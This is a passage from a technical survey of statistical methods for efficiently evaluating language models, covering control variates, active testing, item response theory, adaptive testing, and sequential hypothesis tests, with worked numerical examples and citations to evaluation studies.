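Statisticians call the quantity in brackets a *control variate*. Its long-run average is zero, so subtracting a fixed multiple of it adds no bias, even if the second model is a poor judge. With the best choice of λ, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its former value, where ρ is the correlation between the expert estimate and the control variate. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) applies this method to comparisons between two models and shows that it reduces the number of human annotations needed by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.7 reduces the number by about half, but a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

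High correlations are hard to reach when failures are rare. In the two-class example, a second model that perfectly identified unusual prompts, but only that, would have a ρ² of 0.13. It would reduce the standard error from 0.0055 to 0.0051, the same as fixing the split in proportion to use. To do better, it would have to predict which of the unusual prompts fail.

The cheap marks can come from other sources too. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) uses signals from auxiliary models to make estimates of mathematical ability more precise. Because models generate these signals, researchers can sample them as often as they like. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) combines the correction with stratified sampling, so that human reviewers see fewer responses of the kinds that the LLM judge rates accurately. The savings are largest when the judge is much more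 accurate on some kinds of response than on others and most responses are of the kinds it rates accurately.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines the control variate with LURE. The method subtracts λ times the second model's deviation from its own average from each loss, then applies the LURE weights to the remainder. A large loss that the second model fully predicts adds little to the estimate's error, so sampling concentrates on inputs where the remainder is likely to be large. The acquisition score is the square root of the remainder's expected square, rather than the expected loss. When λ is zero and marking is pass/fail, this score equals the √p of the optimal rule.

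A value of λ that is too large or has the wrong sign makes the estimate worse than LURE alone. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 when the second model tracks the true losses well and λ = ½ as a cautious default. If the second model's loss estimates vary on a similar scale to the true losses, λ = 1 helps when ρ is above ½, and λ = ½ helps when ρ is above ¼. The evaluator can also estimate λ from the labels as they come in, though this adds a small bias that shrinks as labels accumulate.

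They compared the combined method with random sampling, LURE and the active surrogate estimator on four tables of numerical data and two collections of images, with 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions. The combined method had the lowest median squared error in nearly every case. The active surrogate estimator sometimes did better with very few labels, and on one image collection the version of the combined method with λ = 1 only equalled random sampling. Random sampling beat LURE on both image collections, probably because the surrogate tracked the losses poorly. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found for written answers. The experiments did not include language models, so the combined method's advantage may not carry over to them.

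The paper also provides a margin of error, which estimation requires and active testing had long lacked. Berrada and colleagues had offered a method that resamples the weighted losses, but Ashouritaklimi and colleagues object that it treats the losses as independent when each draw depends on the ones before. Their own intervals account for this dependence and are proven valid for large samples. A large-sample proof does not help when the sample is small and a failure has been neglected, as in the example with the weight of 100.

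### What the savings leave out

These methods need fewer labels but more computation. Standard active testing runs the tested model on the entire pool to compute the acquisition scores, though only a few of the responses will be marked. Liu and colleagues run the surrogate ten times per input. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, that means generating 120,320 surrogate answers to reduce the number of labels from 340 to 266. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* notes that the reported budget excludes these answers. If each label takes an hour of a physicist's time, saving 74 hours is well worth the extra computation. But if a program can mark the responses for free, the evaluator would often do better to skip the surrogate and run the tested model on more random inputs.

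Berrada and colleagues found two ways to reduce calls to the tested model. One bases the acquisition score on the surrogate's uncertainty alone, so the tested model runs on only the M selected inputs instead of all N. This still worked well when they used the small Llama to select inputs for the large one. The other, for benchmarks that already have labels, selects inputs using the surrogate's loss on each known answer. It beat random selection on three of four data sets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

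A more basic limit is that LURE and its relatives estimate the average loss over the pool, so their estimates apply to actual use only if the pool resembles it. Even a pool drawn at random from use adds sampling error. In the two-class example, the share of failures among 1,000 random inputs has a standard error of 0.0017, more than half the failure rate, and knowing the loss on every input in the pool would not remove that error. A public benchmark isn't a sample of anyone's use, so an efficient estimate of a model's score on it doesn't measure how often the model fails in use.

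Stratified sampling can partly make up for an unrepresentative pool. If the evaluator knows each class's share of use from traffic records, the pool only has to be representative within each class. The accuracy of the estimate then also depends on the accuracy of those shares. If the evaluator uses a share of 1% for unusual prompts but they actually make up 2% of use, the true failure rate is 0.005, while the stratified estimate will settle at 0.003 however many tests the evaluator runs.

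## Choosing inputs to measure an ability

Sampling and weighting are ways to estimate an average over a stated collection of inputs, such as a week of traffic. Many evaluators instead want to know how good a model is at mathematics, or whether a training run is still improving it, and no particular mix of questions defines the answer. They are estimating an *ability*, a position on a scale inferred from passes and failures on many questions. The theory comes from psychometrics, the study of exams and psychological tests, in which an *item* is a question together with its marking rule.

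A percentage score can't serve as a scale of ability, because it changes with the questions. The same model may score 90% on a school maths test and 20% on an olympiad. *Item response theory* separates the model's effect on the score from the questions' effect by giving each model an ability and each question, or item, a difficulty.

### One scale for models and items

In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability p that a model passes an item is

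p = 1 / (1 + e^−(t − b)),

where t is the model's ability and b is the item's *difficulty*. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. One unit above the difficulty it passes 73% of the time, and three units above, 95%.

The two-parameter model adds the item's *discrimination*, a, which is how sharply the item separates weaker from stronger models:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−a(t − b)).

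A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes the item 62% of the time if the discrimination, a, is 0.5, and 88% of the time if a is 2. When discrimination is very low, strong models fail the item nearly as often as weak ones. The reason is often a wrong answer key. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found this for many such items.

Discrimination also decides how much a pass counts. In the one-parameter model, two models that pass the same number of the same items get the same ability, whichever items they passed. In the two-parameter model each pass counts in proportion to a. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, give an example from WinoGrande, a benchmark of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Two models both scored 83.3%, but one received an ability of 1.2 and the other 0.6, because the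 first passed more of the harder items, which also discriminated better. (Li and colleagues used a version with a third parameter for lucky guesses.)

The formulas use only the difference between a model's ability t and an item's difficulty b, so the zero point is a convention, usually the average ability of the models used to build the scale. An ability of 1.2 is meaningful only relative to those models and the items they were tested on.

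### Fisher information

Suppose the evaluator has a rough estimate of a model's ability t and can run one more item. The model passes the item with probability p and fails it with probability 1 − p. The slope of the log probability of the observed response with respect to t shows which way that response moves the estimate and how strongly. In the one-parameter model, p rises with t at the rate p(1 − p), so the slope is p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p after a pass and −p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = −p after a failure. The estimate therefore moves little after an expected response and much more after a surprising one.

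*Fisher information* is the average of the squared slope over the two possible responses:

p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p² = p(1 − p).

An item's information is largest at p = 0.5, so the most informative item is one that the AI model passes about half the time. The two-parameter response model multiplies the slope at each p by the item's discrimination parameter, a, so the information becomes a²p(1 − p).

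The information from independent responses adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. The table shows three items with a discrimination of 1.

| Pass probability | Information per response | Responses of this kind for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 278 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 2,526 |

A failure on the third item would shift the estimate 99 times as much as a pass. But only one response in a hundred is a failure, and Fisher information averages over both outcomes, so the item provides little information.

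In the two-class example, the model passes unusual prompts with probability 0.8 and ordinary ones with probability 0.999. If both kinds discriminate equally well, an unusual prompt carries 160 times as much information about ability, so an ability test would use only unusual prompts. The best design for estimating the failure rate gave them only 11 of 100 tests. A search for a failure would also use only unusual prompts, but because the model is more likely to fail on them. If the model were certain to fail on every unusual prompt, those prompts would be ideal for the search but would give no information about the ability t.

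On a question with four options, a very weak model still passes a quarter of the time by guessing, so a pass is weaker evidence of ability. Adding guessing to the formula shifts the most informative item a little, from one the model has a 0.5 probability of passing to one it has about a 0.68 probability of passing.

### Computerized adaptive testing

The evaluator cannot know in advance which items a new model will pass half the time, because that depends on the ability the test is supposed to measure. *Computerized adaptive testing*, which educational testing has used for decades, gets around this by re-estimating the ability after every response:

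1. The evaluator collects the responses of many earlier models to every item and fits the difficulties and discriminations. This step is the *calibration*.
2. The new model starts with an estimate of zero, the average ability.
3. From the items not yet used, the evaluator picks the one with the most Fisher information at the current estimate.
4. The evaluator runs the model on that item, marks the response and re-estimates the ability from all responses so far.
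5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the standard error falls below a set limit or the budget runs out.

Suppose each item has a discrimination of 1, and the evaluator assumes beforehand that new models' abilities are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The first item has a difficulty of 0. If the model passes, its estimated ability rises to 0.40, so the second item has a difficulty of about 0.40. If it fails that item, the estimate falls to 0.07. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes about 41 items whose difficulty is close to the model's ability, or 11 if their discrimination is 2.

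If a test stops once it reaches a set precision, its length depends on the model. Hofmann and colleagues tested the model OLMo1-7B throughout its training, ending each test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. The tests needed around 20 items early in training and over 80 midway.

### What adaptive tests have saved

Hofmann and colleagues calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models from that leaderboard, then tested six other models at 61 to 94 points during their training. To check that the estimates reflected more than performance on the chosen items, they used a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that targets the same skill. With 10 adaptively chosen items, the prediction was off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for the percentage score on 10 random items. With 500 items, the average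 errors were 8.3 and 9.1 places.

Much of that gain came from scoring by estimated ability rather than from the choice of items. At 100 items, the percentage score on random items was off by 16.9 places, the ability estimate from random items by 10.6, and the ability estimate from adaptive items by 8.7. Choosing the items mattered more for noise. On a measure of how erratically a score moves from one training checkpoint to the next, the same three methods scored 19.8, 17.8 and 6.1. Adaptive tests also avoided almost all mislabeled questions. A random set of 100 questions from the MMLU exam benchmark contained 0.75 of them on average, and an adaptive set 0.01. Mislabeled film reviews seriously harmed active testing, but in an adaptive test a wrong answer key lowers an item's discrimination, which keeps the item out of the test.

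Li and colleagues calibrated five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models each and measured the difference between the adaptive estimate of ability and the estimate based on every item. With their strictest stopping rule, a standard error of 0.1, the tests used an average of 41 to 89 items, depending on the benchmark. On four benchmarks, the adaptive tests had a smaller average error than 100 random items. On the fifth, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, the error was the same. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, 41 of 5,600 items gave an error of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items.

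The average error of 0.157 is a reason to distrust the stated precision. If errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 0.1, their average size is 0.08. Average errors were close to that on two benchmarks, but nearly twice as large on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K. Some models may have reached the 500-item limit before reaching the target precision. The standard error formula also ignores any error in the calibrated difficulties and discriminations, because it treats them as exact.

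Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended the method to scores between 0 and 1, for outputs such as summaries and translations that don't simply pass or fail. They kept the one-parameter curve as the expected score μ and assumed that scores vary around it with variance kμ(1 − μ), where k is a noise level estimated from the calibration data. They used μ(1 − μ)/k as an item's information, so the best item is again one on which the model is expected to score about one half.

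Balkır and colleagues also changed the stopping rule, because they wanted to rank models. Testing ends when the order of every neighbouring pair is clear at a chosen level of confidence. Until then, each further test goes to a model in an unclear pair, with cheaper models preferred. Across five tasks, this method used 2% of the items and produced rankings with a correlation of 0.75 (Kendall's tau) to the full ranking. The correlation for random sampling at the same cost was 0.13 lower. The 2% excludes calibration, which requires every earlier model to respond to every item, and the method only recovers that cost after about 70 model evaluations. Adaptive testing is therefore usually not worthwhile for an evaluator with one model and a new set of questions.

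### Several abilities at once

A model can be good at writing database queries and bad at reading charts. A multidimensional model represents the tested model by a list of abilities **t** and each item by a list of weights **α** for how strongly the item draws on each ability. The pass probability p is the same curve as before, applied to **α**·**t** − b. The information from one response is now a matrix, p(1 − p)**αα**ᵀ, whose diagonal entries concern single abilities and whose other entries concern pairs. The matrices from separate responses add up to a total **I**, whose inverse **I**⁻¹ approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated abilities.

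One information matrix can be better than another for one ability and worse for a second, so the evaluator has to decide what "most informative" means. *D-optimal* selection picks the item that maximizes the determinant of the total information matrix **I**, which minimizes the determinant of **I**⁻¹. With two abilities, the plausible values form an ellipse around the estimate, and its area is proportional to the square root of the determinant of **I**⁻¹. D-optimal selection therefore minimizes the area of the ellipse, or its volume if there are more abilities.

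The calculation is simple, because one more response multiplies the determinant of **I** by

1 + p(1 − p) · **α**ᵀ**I**⁻¹**α**.

The factor **α**ᵀ**I**⁻¹**α** is the current variance of the estimate for the mix of abilities that the item draws on. D-optimal selection therefore favors items whose outcomes are uncertain and depend on abilities the evaluator hasn't yet estimated precisely. Suppose the variance of the estimate is 0.1 for database queries and 0.4 for charts, with no covariance. A query item with a pass probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, and a chart item with a pass probability of 0.8 scores 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the evaluator tests the chart item next. If the evaluator instead added up the diagonal of the new information, the query item would score 0.25 and the chart item 0.16, and the evaluator would test database queries again.

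The best evidence that this matters comes from *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026), a study of a company's data-analysis agent that developers change constantly. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. She and Lin calibrated on the first 287 of 574 past runs and used the other 287 to see how well a partial test recovers the full benchmark score. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

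| Questions run | Random | Adaptive, one ability | Adaptive, several abilities | Fixed subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.41 | 6.46 | 2.81 | 3.37 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 1.97 | 2.71 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.37 | 1.03 | 1.43 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.06 |

With a single ability, adaptive testing was no better than random sampling up to 75 questions and clearly worse at 50. With several abilities and D-optimal selection, adaptive testing had the lowest error of the four at every size in the table.

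If the evaluator wants to predict something specific, a small uncertainty ellipse is useful only as far as it improves that prediction. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, preferred *V-optimal* selection, which minimizes the variance of the predictions on the target benchmarks' items. They collected the results of 65 models on 163 tasks and held ten models at a time out of the calibration. For a held-out model, 16 responses were enough to predict its scores on 112 of the tasks with an average error below 7%, although none of the 16 came from those tasks. Dividing each item's value by the number of tokens (fragments of text) needed to run it reduced the total needed for that accuracy from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

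### Fixed subsets

She and Lin measured the lowest errors with adaptive testing but deployed a fixed subset of questions. Their system runs questions in parallel, whereas an adaptive test needs each response before it can choose the next question. Developers also want to see which questions start failing after a change, which requires testing every version on the same questions.

Their subset is meant to be representative. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided the list into one equal group for each question they wanted to keep, and took the middle question of each group. This is like stratified sampling with one question per group, except that the questions aren't chosen at random, so the estimate isn't guaranteed to be unbiased. This method beat random sampling at all four sizes in the table. More elaborate methods, which grouped questions by the pattern of past responses or by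 their fitted parameters, did worse than random sampling once the subset had 200 or more questions.

A fixed subset can instead be chosen to be informative. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) built one by repeatedly adding the item that most reduced the standard errors of the ability estimates, summed over all the calibration models. They compared it with adaptive selection on six safety benchmarks, where "ability" means a tendency to respond safely. They scored each method by the rank correlation between its results and the full benchmark's results for ten models left out of the calibration.

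On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six items chosen adaptively gave a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.88 for six from the informative fixed subset and 0.73 for six chosen at random. With 38 items, the three methods were close, at 0.94 for adaptive selection, 0.95 for the fixed subset and 0.93 for random selection. An adaptive test needed 51 of 1,000 items to exceed a correlation of 0.90 on a collection of human-written attacks, and 78 of 1,273 on a test of hazardous biology knowledge.

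Adaptive selection compared less favourably with random selection on the other benchmarks. Random selection did just as well on HarmBench, a set of direct harmful requests. On SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions, random selection passed 0.90 at about 556 items, while adaptive selection had only reached 0.82 after 3,000. Only 19 models were left for calibration on SafetyBench, so each item's discrimination was estimated from 19 responses, and the highest estimates may have been partly due to chance. A version of the informative subset that had to cover all levels of difficulty reached 0.91, also with 3,000 items.

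All these figures measure how well the items rank models. An evaluator who uses six items to put ten models in nearly the right order still has almost no idea how often any of those models responds unsafely.

### Why the pass rate on selected items is not the score

Adaptive selection is designed to choose items that the model passes half the time, so a good adaptive test pushes every model's pass rate towards 50%. A model that would pass 90% of the full benchmark and one that would pass 30% can both end up near 50%, on different items, so their pass rates on the adaptive test don't estimate their benchmark scores.

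Importance weights cannot repair this, because always picking the most informative item leaves nothing to chance. The evaluator instead has to fill in the missing results from the fitted curves:

estimated score = (passes observed + sum of predicted pass probabilities on the untested items) / number of items.

If a model passes 110 of 200 selected questions and the curves predict an average pass probability of 0.83 on the other 319, the estimated score is (110 + 265)/519, or 72%, while the raw pass rate on the selected questions is 55%. She and Lin used this calculation for the adaptive tests in the table. The calculation uses the item response model as a surrogate, so errors in its predictions directly affect the estimated score, as with the active surrogate estimators of Kossen and colleagues.

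Random items sometimes work better than informative ones for this calculation. When Li and colleagues rebuilt GSM8K scores from 70 adaptive items, the average error was 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 from 100 random items. Seventy random items would probably have had an error of about 3.1 points (2.6 × √(100/70)), still lower than the adaptive test's. On the other four benchmarks, the two methods were within 0.4 points of each other, and the adaptive tests used fewer items.

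### When the scale does not fit

Everything so far relies on a curve fitted to other models' responses, which can fail when the items don't all measure a single ability. Hofmann and colleagues at first fitted one scale to all six benchmarks. One of their models, Amber-6.7B, gets worse during training on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, but its estimated ability on the common scale rose. Most items measure general competence, so the fit gave the most weight to the TruthfulQA items that follow the same trend, and the estimate didn't show the decline in truthfulness. Hofmann and colleagues then fitted a separate scale for each benchmark. Unlike She and Lin with their agent, they found no consistent gain from allowing two to five abilities within a benchmark, so the number of abilities has to be chosen using the data.

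A single scale is less plausible for safety. Spagliardi and colleagues concede that a model may withstand direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. Common filters make such exceptions harder to see. Li and colleagues discarded questions whose results correlated below 0.1 with the total score, and Balkır and colleagues discarded those with a negative correlation. These filters remove faulty questions, but they also remove any that more capable models really do get wrong more often, a pattern a safety evaluator would want to know about.

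A question's difficulty also has to stay the same between calibration and testing, and the evidence that it does is mixed. She and Lin applied their fixed subset of questions to 299 runs of five other families of agents without recalibrating it. With 200 questions, the error was 1.49 points, compared with 1.86 for random sampling and 1.43 on the original agent. They take this as a sign that the fit captures something intrinsic about the questions. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against that interpretation and treat the parameters as specific to the models used in calibration. Their warning seems safer to follow, since She and Lin tested only one benchmark in one organization. A question also stops being difficult once its answer is in a new model's training data, and an earlier calibration can't reflect that.

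A cruder form of the assumption did badly in the same study. She and Lin tried reusing the old result for every question whose outcome had hardly varied in the past week, and running only the rest. When this left 69% of the questions to run, the error was 1.54 points, because too many of the reused results were out of date. Randomly sampling 67% of the questions gave an error of 0.93 points.

New models may also differ from those used for calibration. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a science exam, on models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. When they held out one whole family of models with an unusual architecture, the error was 0.091. Models much stronger than any in the calibration are a more serious problem. Hofmann and colleagues explain that items no calibration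 model has solved all get the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a stronger model quickly reaches these items and cannot distinguish the hard ones from the nearly impossible ones. Developers of leading models often face this problem, and the only remedy is to recalibrate as stronger models appear.

### Items that nearly every model passes

Li and colleagues removed every item with an average accuracy above 95% before they began. Keeping these items would have changed little, because a test that selects items for how informative they are would rarely choose them. Leaving them out is right for measuring ability, because an item that every model passes doesn't help to tell the models' abilities apart.

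A safety benchmark may consist largely of such items. In the data of Spagliardi and colleagues, 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the human-written attacks. They point out that the ability scale still separates these models, with values from 1.19 to 6.06, while raw scores such as 0.957 and 0.999 look alike. But those two scores differ clearly when expressed as 43 unsafe responses per 1,000 attacks versus 1, which is the comparison someone worried about harm would make.

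Suppose 76 of 77 models refuse a request for help with a nerve agent. The request has almost no effect on the ranking, and an adaptive test would instead select borderline requests on which the models disagree. But it may be the most important item in the benchmark for the developer of the one model that didn't refuse.

The same holds for rare failures within one model. In the two-class example, ordinary prompts account for a third of all failures, but an adaptive test would never select an ordinary prompt. If an update raised the failure probability on ordinary prompts from 0.001 to 0.01, the overall failure rate would quadruple, from 0.3% to 1.2%, but the adaptive test would show no change in ability because it contains only unusual prompts.

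## Choosing inputs to decide between stated hypotheses

An evaluator who suspects that an update has made a model fail more often on ordinary prompts can test this by stating two hypotheses (the failure probability is still 0.001, or it is now 0.01) and choosing inputs whose responses distinguish between them. Many practical questions have this form, such as whether a patch worked or whether a provider is serving the model it advertises.

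### How fast evidence accumulates

Suppose a model is either sound or faulty, and the evaluator can test two inputs. Input A fails with probability 0.01 if the model is sound and 0.10 if it is faulty. Input B fails with probability 0.45 if the model is sound and 0.60 if it is faulty.

The *likelihood ratio* of a response is its probability if the model is faulty divided by its probability if the model is sound. A failure on A has a ratio of 10 (0.10/0.01) and a pass has a ratio of 0.91 (0.90/0.99). A failure on B has a ratio of 1.33 and a pass has a ratio of 0.73. Ratios from independent responses multiply, so two failures and ten passes on A give a ratio of about 39 in favor of a fault. An evaluator who starts with even odds and reaches a ratio of 100 can be 99% sure that the model is faulty.

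It is easier to add logarithms than to multiply ratios. The natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio measures evidence in units called *nats*, and a ratio of 100 is 4.6 nats. The average evidence that one response gives for the true hypothesis against a rival is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If the true hypothesis gives response y the probability P(y) and the rival gives it Q(y), the divergence is

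D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

If the model is faulty, a response to A gives 0.10 × ln 10 + 0.90 × ln 0.91 = 0.144 nats on average, and a response to B gives 0.045. Dividing 4.6 (ln 100) by these rates gives roughly how many responses are needed to reach a ratio of 100.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence per response if the model is faulty | 0.144 nats | 0.045 nats |
| Responses needed for a ratio of 100 | 32 | 102 |
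| Evidence per response if the model is sound | 0.071 nats | 0.046 nats |
| Responses needed for a ratio of 100 | 65 | 101 |
| p(1 − p) if the model is faulty | 0.09 | 0.24 |

A is the better input whichever hypothesis is true, unless its responses take much more work to mark. A sound model fails on B 45% of the time, so a failure there is weak evidence of a fault. Someone designing an ability test would still choose B, because B's Fisher information, p(1 − p), is higher. So would someone who only wanted to see a failure, because a faulty model fails on B six times as often as on A.

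Fisher information ranks the inputs differently because it assumes that a change in ability shifts the log odds of failure equally on all items with the same discrimination. The fault in this example shifts the log odds by 2.4 on A and 0.6 on B. For small shifts, the KL divergence is about half the Fisher information times the square of the shift. A's shift is four times as large as B's, so its square is sixteen times as large, which outweighs B's higher Fisher information.

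The same calculation applies to the suspected update. If the failure probability on ordinary prompts has risen to 0.01, each ordinary prompt yields 0.014 nats, and about 330 of them give a likelihood ratio of 100. Unusual prompts yield no information because the update did not affect them.

### Chernoff's sequential design

With more than two hypotheses, the best input depends on which one is true, and the evaluator doesn't know that yet. In 1959, the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed acting on the current best guess and revising it after every response. Naghshvar and Javidi (2013), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, describe his rule and extend it. They count the cost of an evaluation as the expected number of tests plus L times the probability of a wrong conclusion, so L is the number of tests that avoiding a mistake is worth. The rule then works as follows:

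1. The evaluator finds the hypothesis that is most probable given the responses so far.
2. For each possible mix of inputs, the evaluator computes the average KL divergence between that hypothesis and every rival, and picks the mix for which the smallest of these divergences is largest.
3. The evaluator draws the next input from that mix and updates the probabilities.
4. Testing stops when one hypothesis has a probability of at least 1 − 1/L.

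Suppose an update may have introduced one of two faults. A leak fault raises the failure probability on input A from 0.01 to 0.10. A citation fault raises it on another input, C, from 0.01 to 0.20. Neither fault affects the other input. While the most probable hypothesis is that the update is sound, a response to A gives evidence only against the leak fault, 0.071 nats on average, and a response to C gives evidence only against the citation fault, 0.181 nats on average. The rule assigns 72% of the tests to A and 28% to C, which makes the evidence against each fault grow at 0.051 nats per test. Ruling out both faults at a likelihood ratio of 100 then takes about 90 tests, compared with 129 for an equal split. If failures on A make the leak fault the most probable hypothesis, all further tests go to A, because A separates the leak fault from both other hypotheses.

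Chernoff showed that the total cost of his rule approaches the lowest possible cost, in relative terms, as L grows. His proof assumed that every input can distinguish every pair of hypotheses, which isn't true of A or C. Naghshvar and Javidi removed this assumption by adding an earlier phase. Until one hypothesis passes a threshold above one half, the evaluator uses a mix that separates all pairs, and only then switches to Chernoff's rule. (In the example, the early mix is also 72% to 28%.)

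A more serious weakness is that Chernoff's guarantee holds for a fixed number of hypotheses. If there are thousands, the evaluator may use most of the tests narrowing them down before any one hypothesis is clearly the most likely. Naghshvar and Javidi's second policy compares each hypothesis with a weighted average of all the others. Under a technical condition, the number of tests then grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. No method can achieve slower growth, because each response can remove only a limited amount of uncertainty. A pass/fail response carries at most one bit, so identifying one of 94 equally likely models with near certainty takes at least seven such tests. Naghshvar and Javidi also prove that, with many equally likely hypotheses and a small enough penalty for mistakes, the optimal policy is to guess without testing.

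### One formula for detection and estimation

Chernoff's rule relies on a favored hypothesis. *Expected information gain* instead averages over everything the evaluator still considers possible. It is the expected fall in uncertainty about a chosen unknown u after seeing the response y to an input, a measure that Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, credit to Lindley in 1956:

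expected information gain = H(u) − average of H(u given y).

H is the *entropy*, −Σ p · ln p over the possible values. It is zero if the evaluator is certain and 0.69 nats if two values are equally likely. An equivalent form is easier to calculate:

expected information gain = H(y) − average of H(y given u).

An input therefore has a high gain if the evaluator cannot predict the response now but could after learning u. If the response would still be a coin toss once u was known, the response carries no information about u.

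To decide whether the model is "sound" or "faulty", let u be its state, with even odds for each. The model fails on input A with an average probability of 0.055, so the entropy of its response is 0.213 nats. Knowing the state would reduce this to 0.191 on average, a gain of 0.022. For input B, it would reduce the entropy from 0.692 to 0.681, a gain of only 0.011, because most of the uncertainty about the response is noise.

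When the goal is to measure an ability, u is that ability. If the evaluator's uncertainty about it is roughly normal with variance v, an item with Fisher information J has a gain of about ½ ln(1 + vJ). At a variance of 0.09 and a discrimination of 1, the gain is 0.011 nats for an item that the model passes half the time and 0.004 nats for one that it passes 90% of the time, so the items rank in the same order as before. If u is the overall failure rate, the gain is largest for the test expected to reduce the variance of the estimate most. Stratified sampling assigns tests one at a time by nearly the same rule.

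So detection and estimation can use the same formula with a different unknown, u. In practice, the probabilities are hard to supply, because the evaluator needs a believable response distribution for every value of u. Picking the input with the highest gain each time also accounts for only the next response.

Hartmann and colleagues tested the measure on Twenty Questions, where u is a hidden object and the inputs are yes-or-no questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with one reward for high-gain questions and another for correct guesses, and its success rate more than doubled. A 14-billion-parameter model improved much less, by 4.2 percentage points for animals and 1.8 for plants.

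### Testing a hypothesis and measuring it at once

A hypothesis often leaves a number open. "The model is faulty" may not state how bad the fault is, and the evaluator may want to know both. The information that a response gives about the hypothesis and its open parameters together splits exactly into two parts:

joint information = information about which hypothesis holds + information about the parameters, given the hypothesis.

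Suppose the fault has a mild and a severe form, which are equally likely. Both raise the failure probability on A to 0.10. The mild form leaves the failure probability on B at 0.45 and the severe form raises it to 0.75, so the average for a faulty model is still 0.60. The table gives the information gain, in nats, from one response, starting from even odds that the model is faulty.

| | Whether there is a fault | How severe it is | Joint |
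|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.022 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Input B | 0.011 | 0.024 | 0.035 |

An evaluator who adds the two parts will test B, although A gives twice as much information about whether there is a fault. A *compound design* makes this trade-off explicit by giving the parts different weights. In this example, A is the better input if information about whether there is a fault gets more than 68% of the weight.

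*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares the joint criterion with each of its parts. In the paper's system, a language model proposes equations for an unknown process, a numerical program fits them, and the chosen criterion is used to select the next experiment. The joint criterion led to the lowest final prediction error on two sets of simulated science problems, though on one set the other criteria did nearly as well by the end. Good prediction requires both the right equation and the right parameters, so measuring prediction error favors the joint criterion by construction. The result therefore doesn't show that someone who only has to decide between hypotheses should use it.

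An older branch of statistics reached the same conflict through regression. Atkinson and Fedorov introduced *T-optimality*, which treats one hypothesis as true and lets its rival adjust its parameters to fit as well as it can. The T-optimal design is the one under which the rival's best fit is as bad as possible. With η(x) for the true average response at input x, and η₂(x, θ₂) for the rival's prediction with parameters θ₂, it maximizes

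min over θ₂ of Σ w(x) · (η(x) − η₂(x, θ₂))²,

where w(x) is the share of tests at x. Replacing the squared difference with a KL divergence extends the method to pass/fail responses.

*Optimal Discrimination Designs* (Dette and Titoff, 2009) works through an example that could describe how a model's average score changes with conversation length x, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. One hypothesis is the curve 1 + x + x³, and the rival is any straight line. The line that stays closest to the curve is 1 + 1.75x. The largest gap between them is 0.25, which occurs at exactly four lengths: −1, −½, ½ and 1. Every T-optimal design puts all its tests at those lengths.

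One such design leaves out −1 and divides the tests among −½, ½ and 1 in the ratio 1 : 3 : 2. It is as good as any for showing that the relationship is not a straight line, but three lengths cannot determine the four coefficients of a cubic curve. Dette and Titoff prove that this often happens when one hypothesis extends the other. Here, many designs are equally good for discrimination, so the evaluator can choose among them by a second criterion without losing any power to discriminate. Choosing by D-optimality, which minimizes the volume of uncertainty about the coefficients, puts a sixth of the tests at each end and a third at each of the inner lengths. If only one design is T-optimal and it can't estimate the parameters, the evaluator has to give up some power to discriminate in order to estimate them.

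### Betting against a hypothesis

Evaluators often look at results as they arrive and stop when the results seem convincing. This raises the false positive rate of an ordinary test, which assumes a fixed number of responses. A *betting test*, or e-process, keeps its guarantee on false positives no matter when the evaluator stops.

Suppose an evaluator is testing the claim that a model's failure probability on a certain kind of prompt is at most 0.05, but suspects it is 0.20. The evaluator bets against the claim with an imaginary capital of 1. After each response, the capital is multiplied by the probability of that result if the failure probability is 0.20, divided by its probability if the failure probability is 0.05. A failure multiplies the capital by 4 (0.20/0.05), and a pass multiplies it by 0.842 (0.80/0.95). If the true failure probability is 0.05, the average factor is 0.05 × 4 +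 0.95 × 0.842 = 1, so the bet is fair. If it is lower, the capital shrinks on average.

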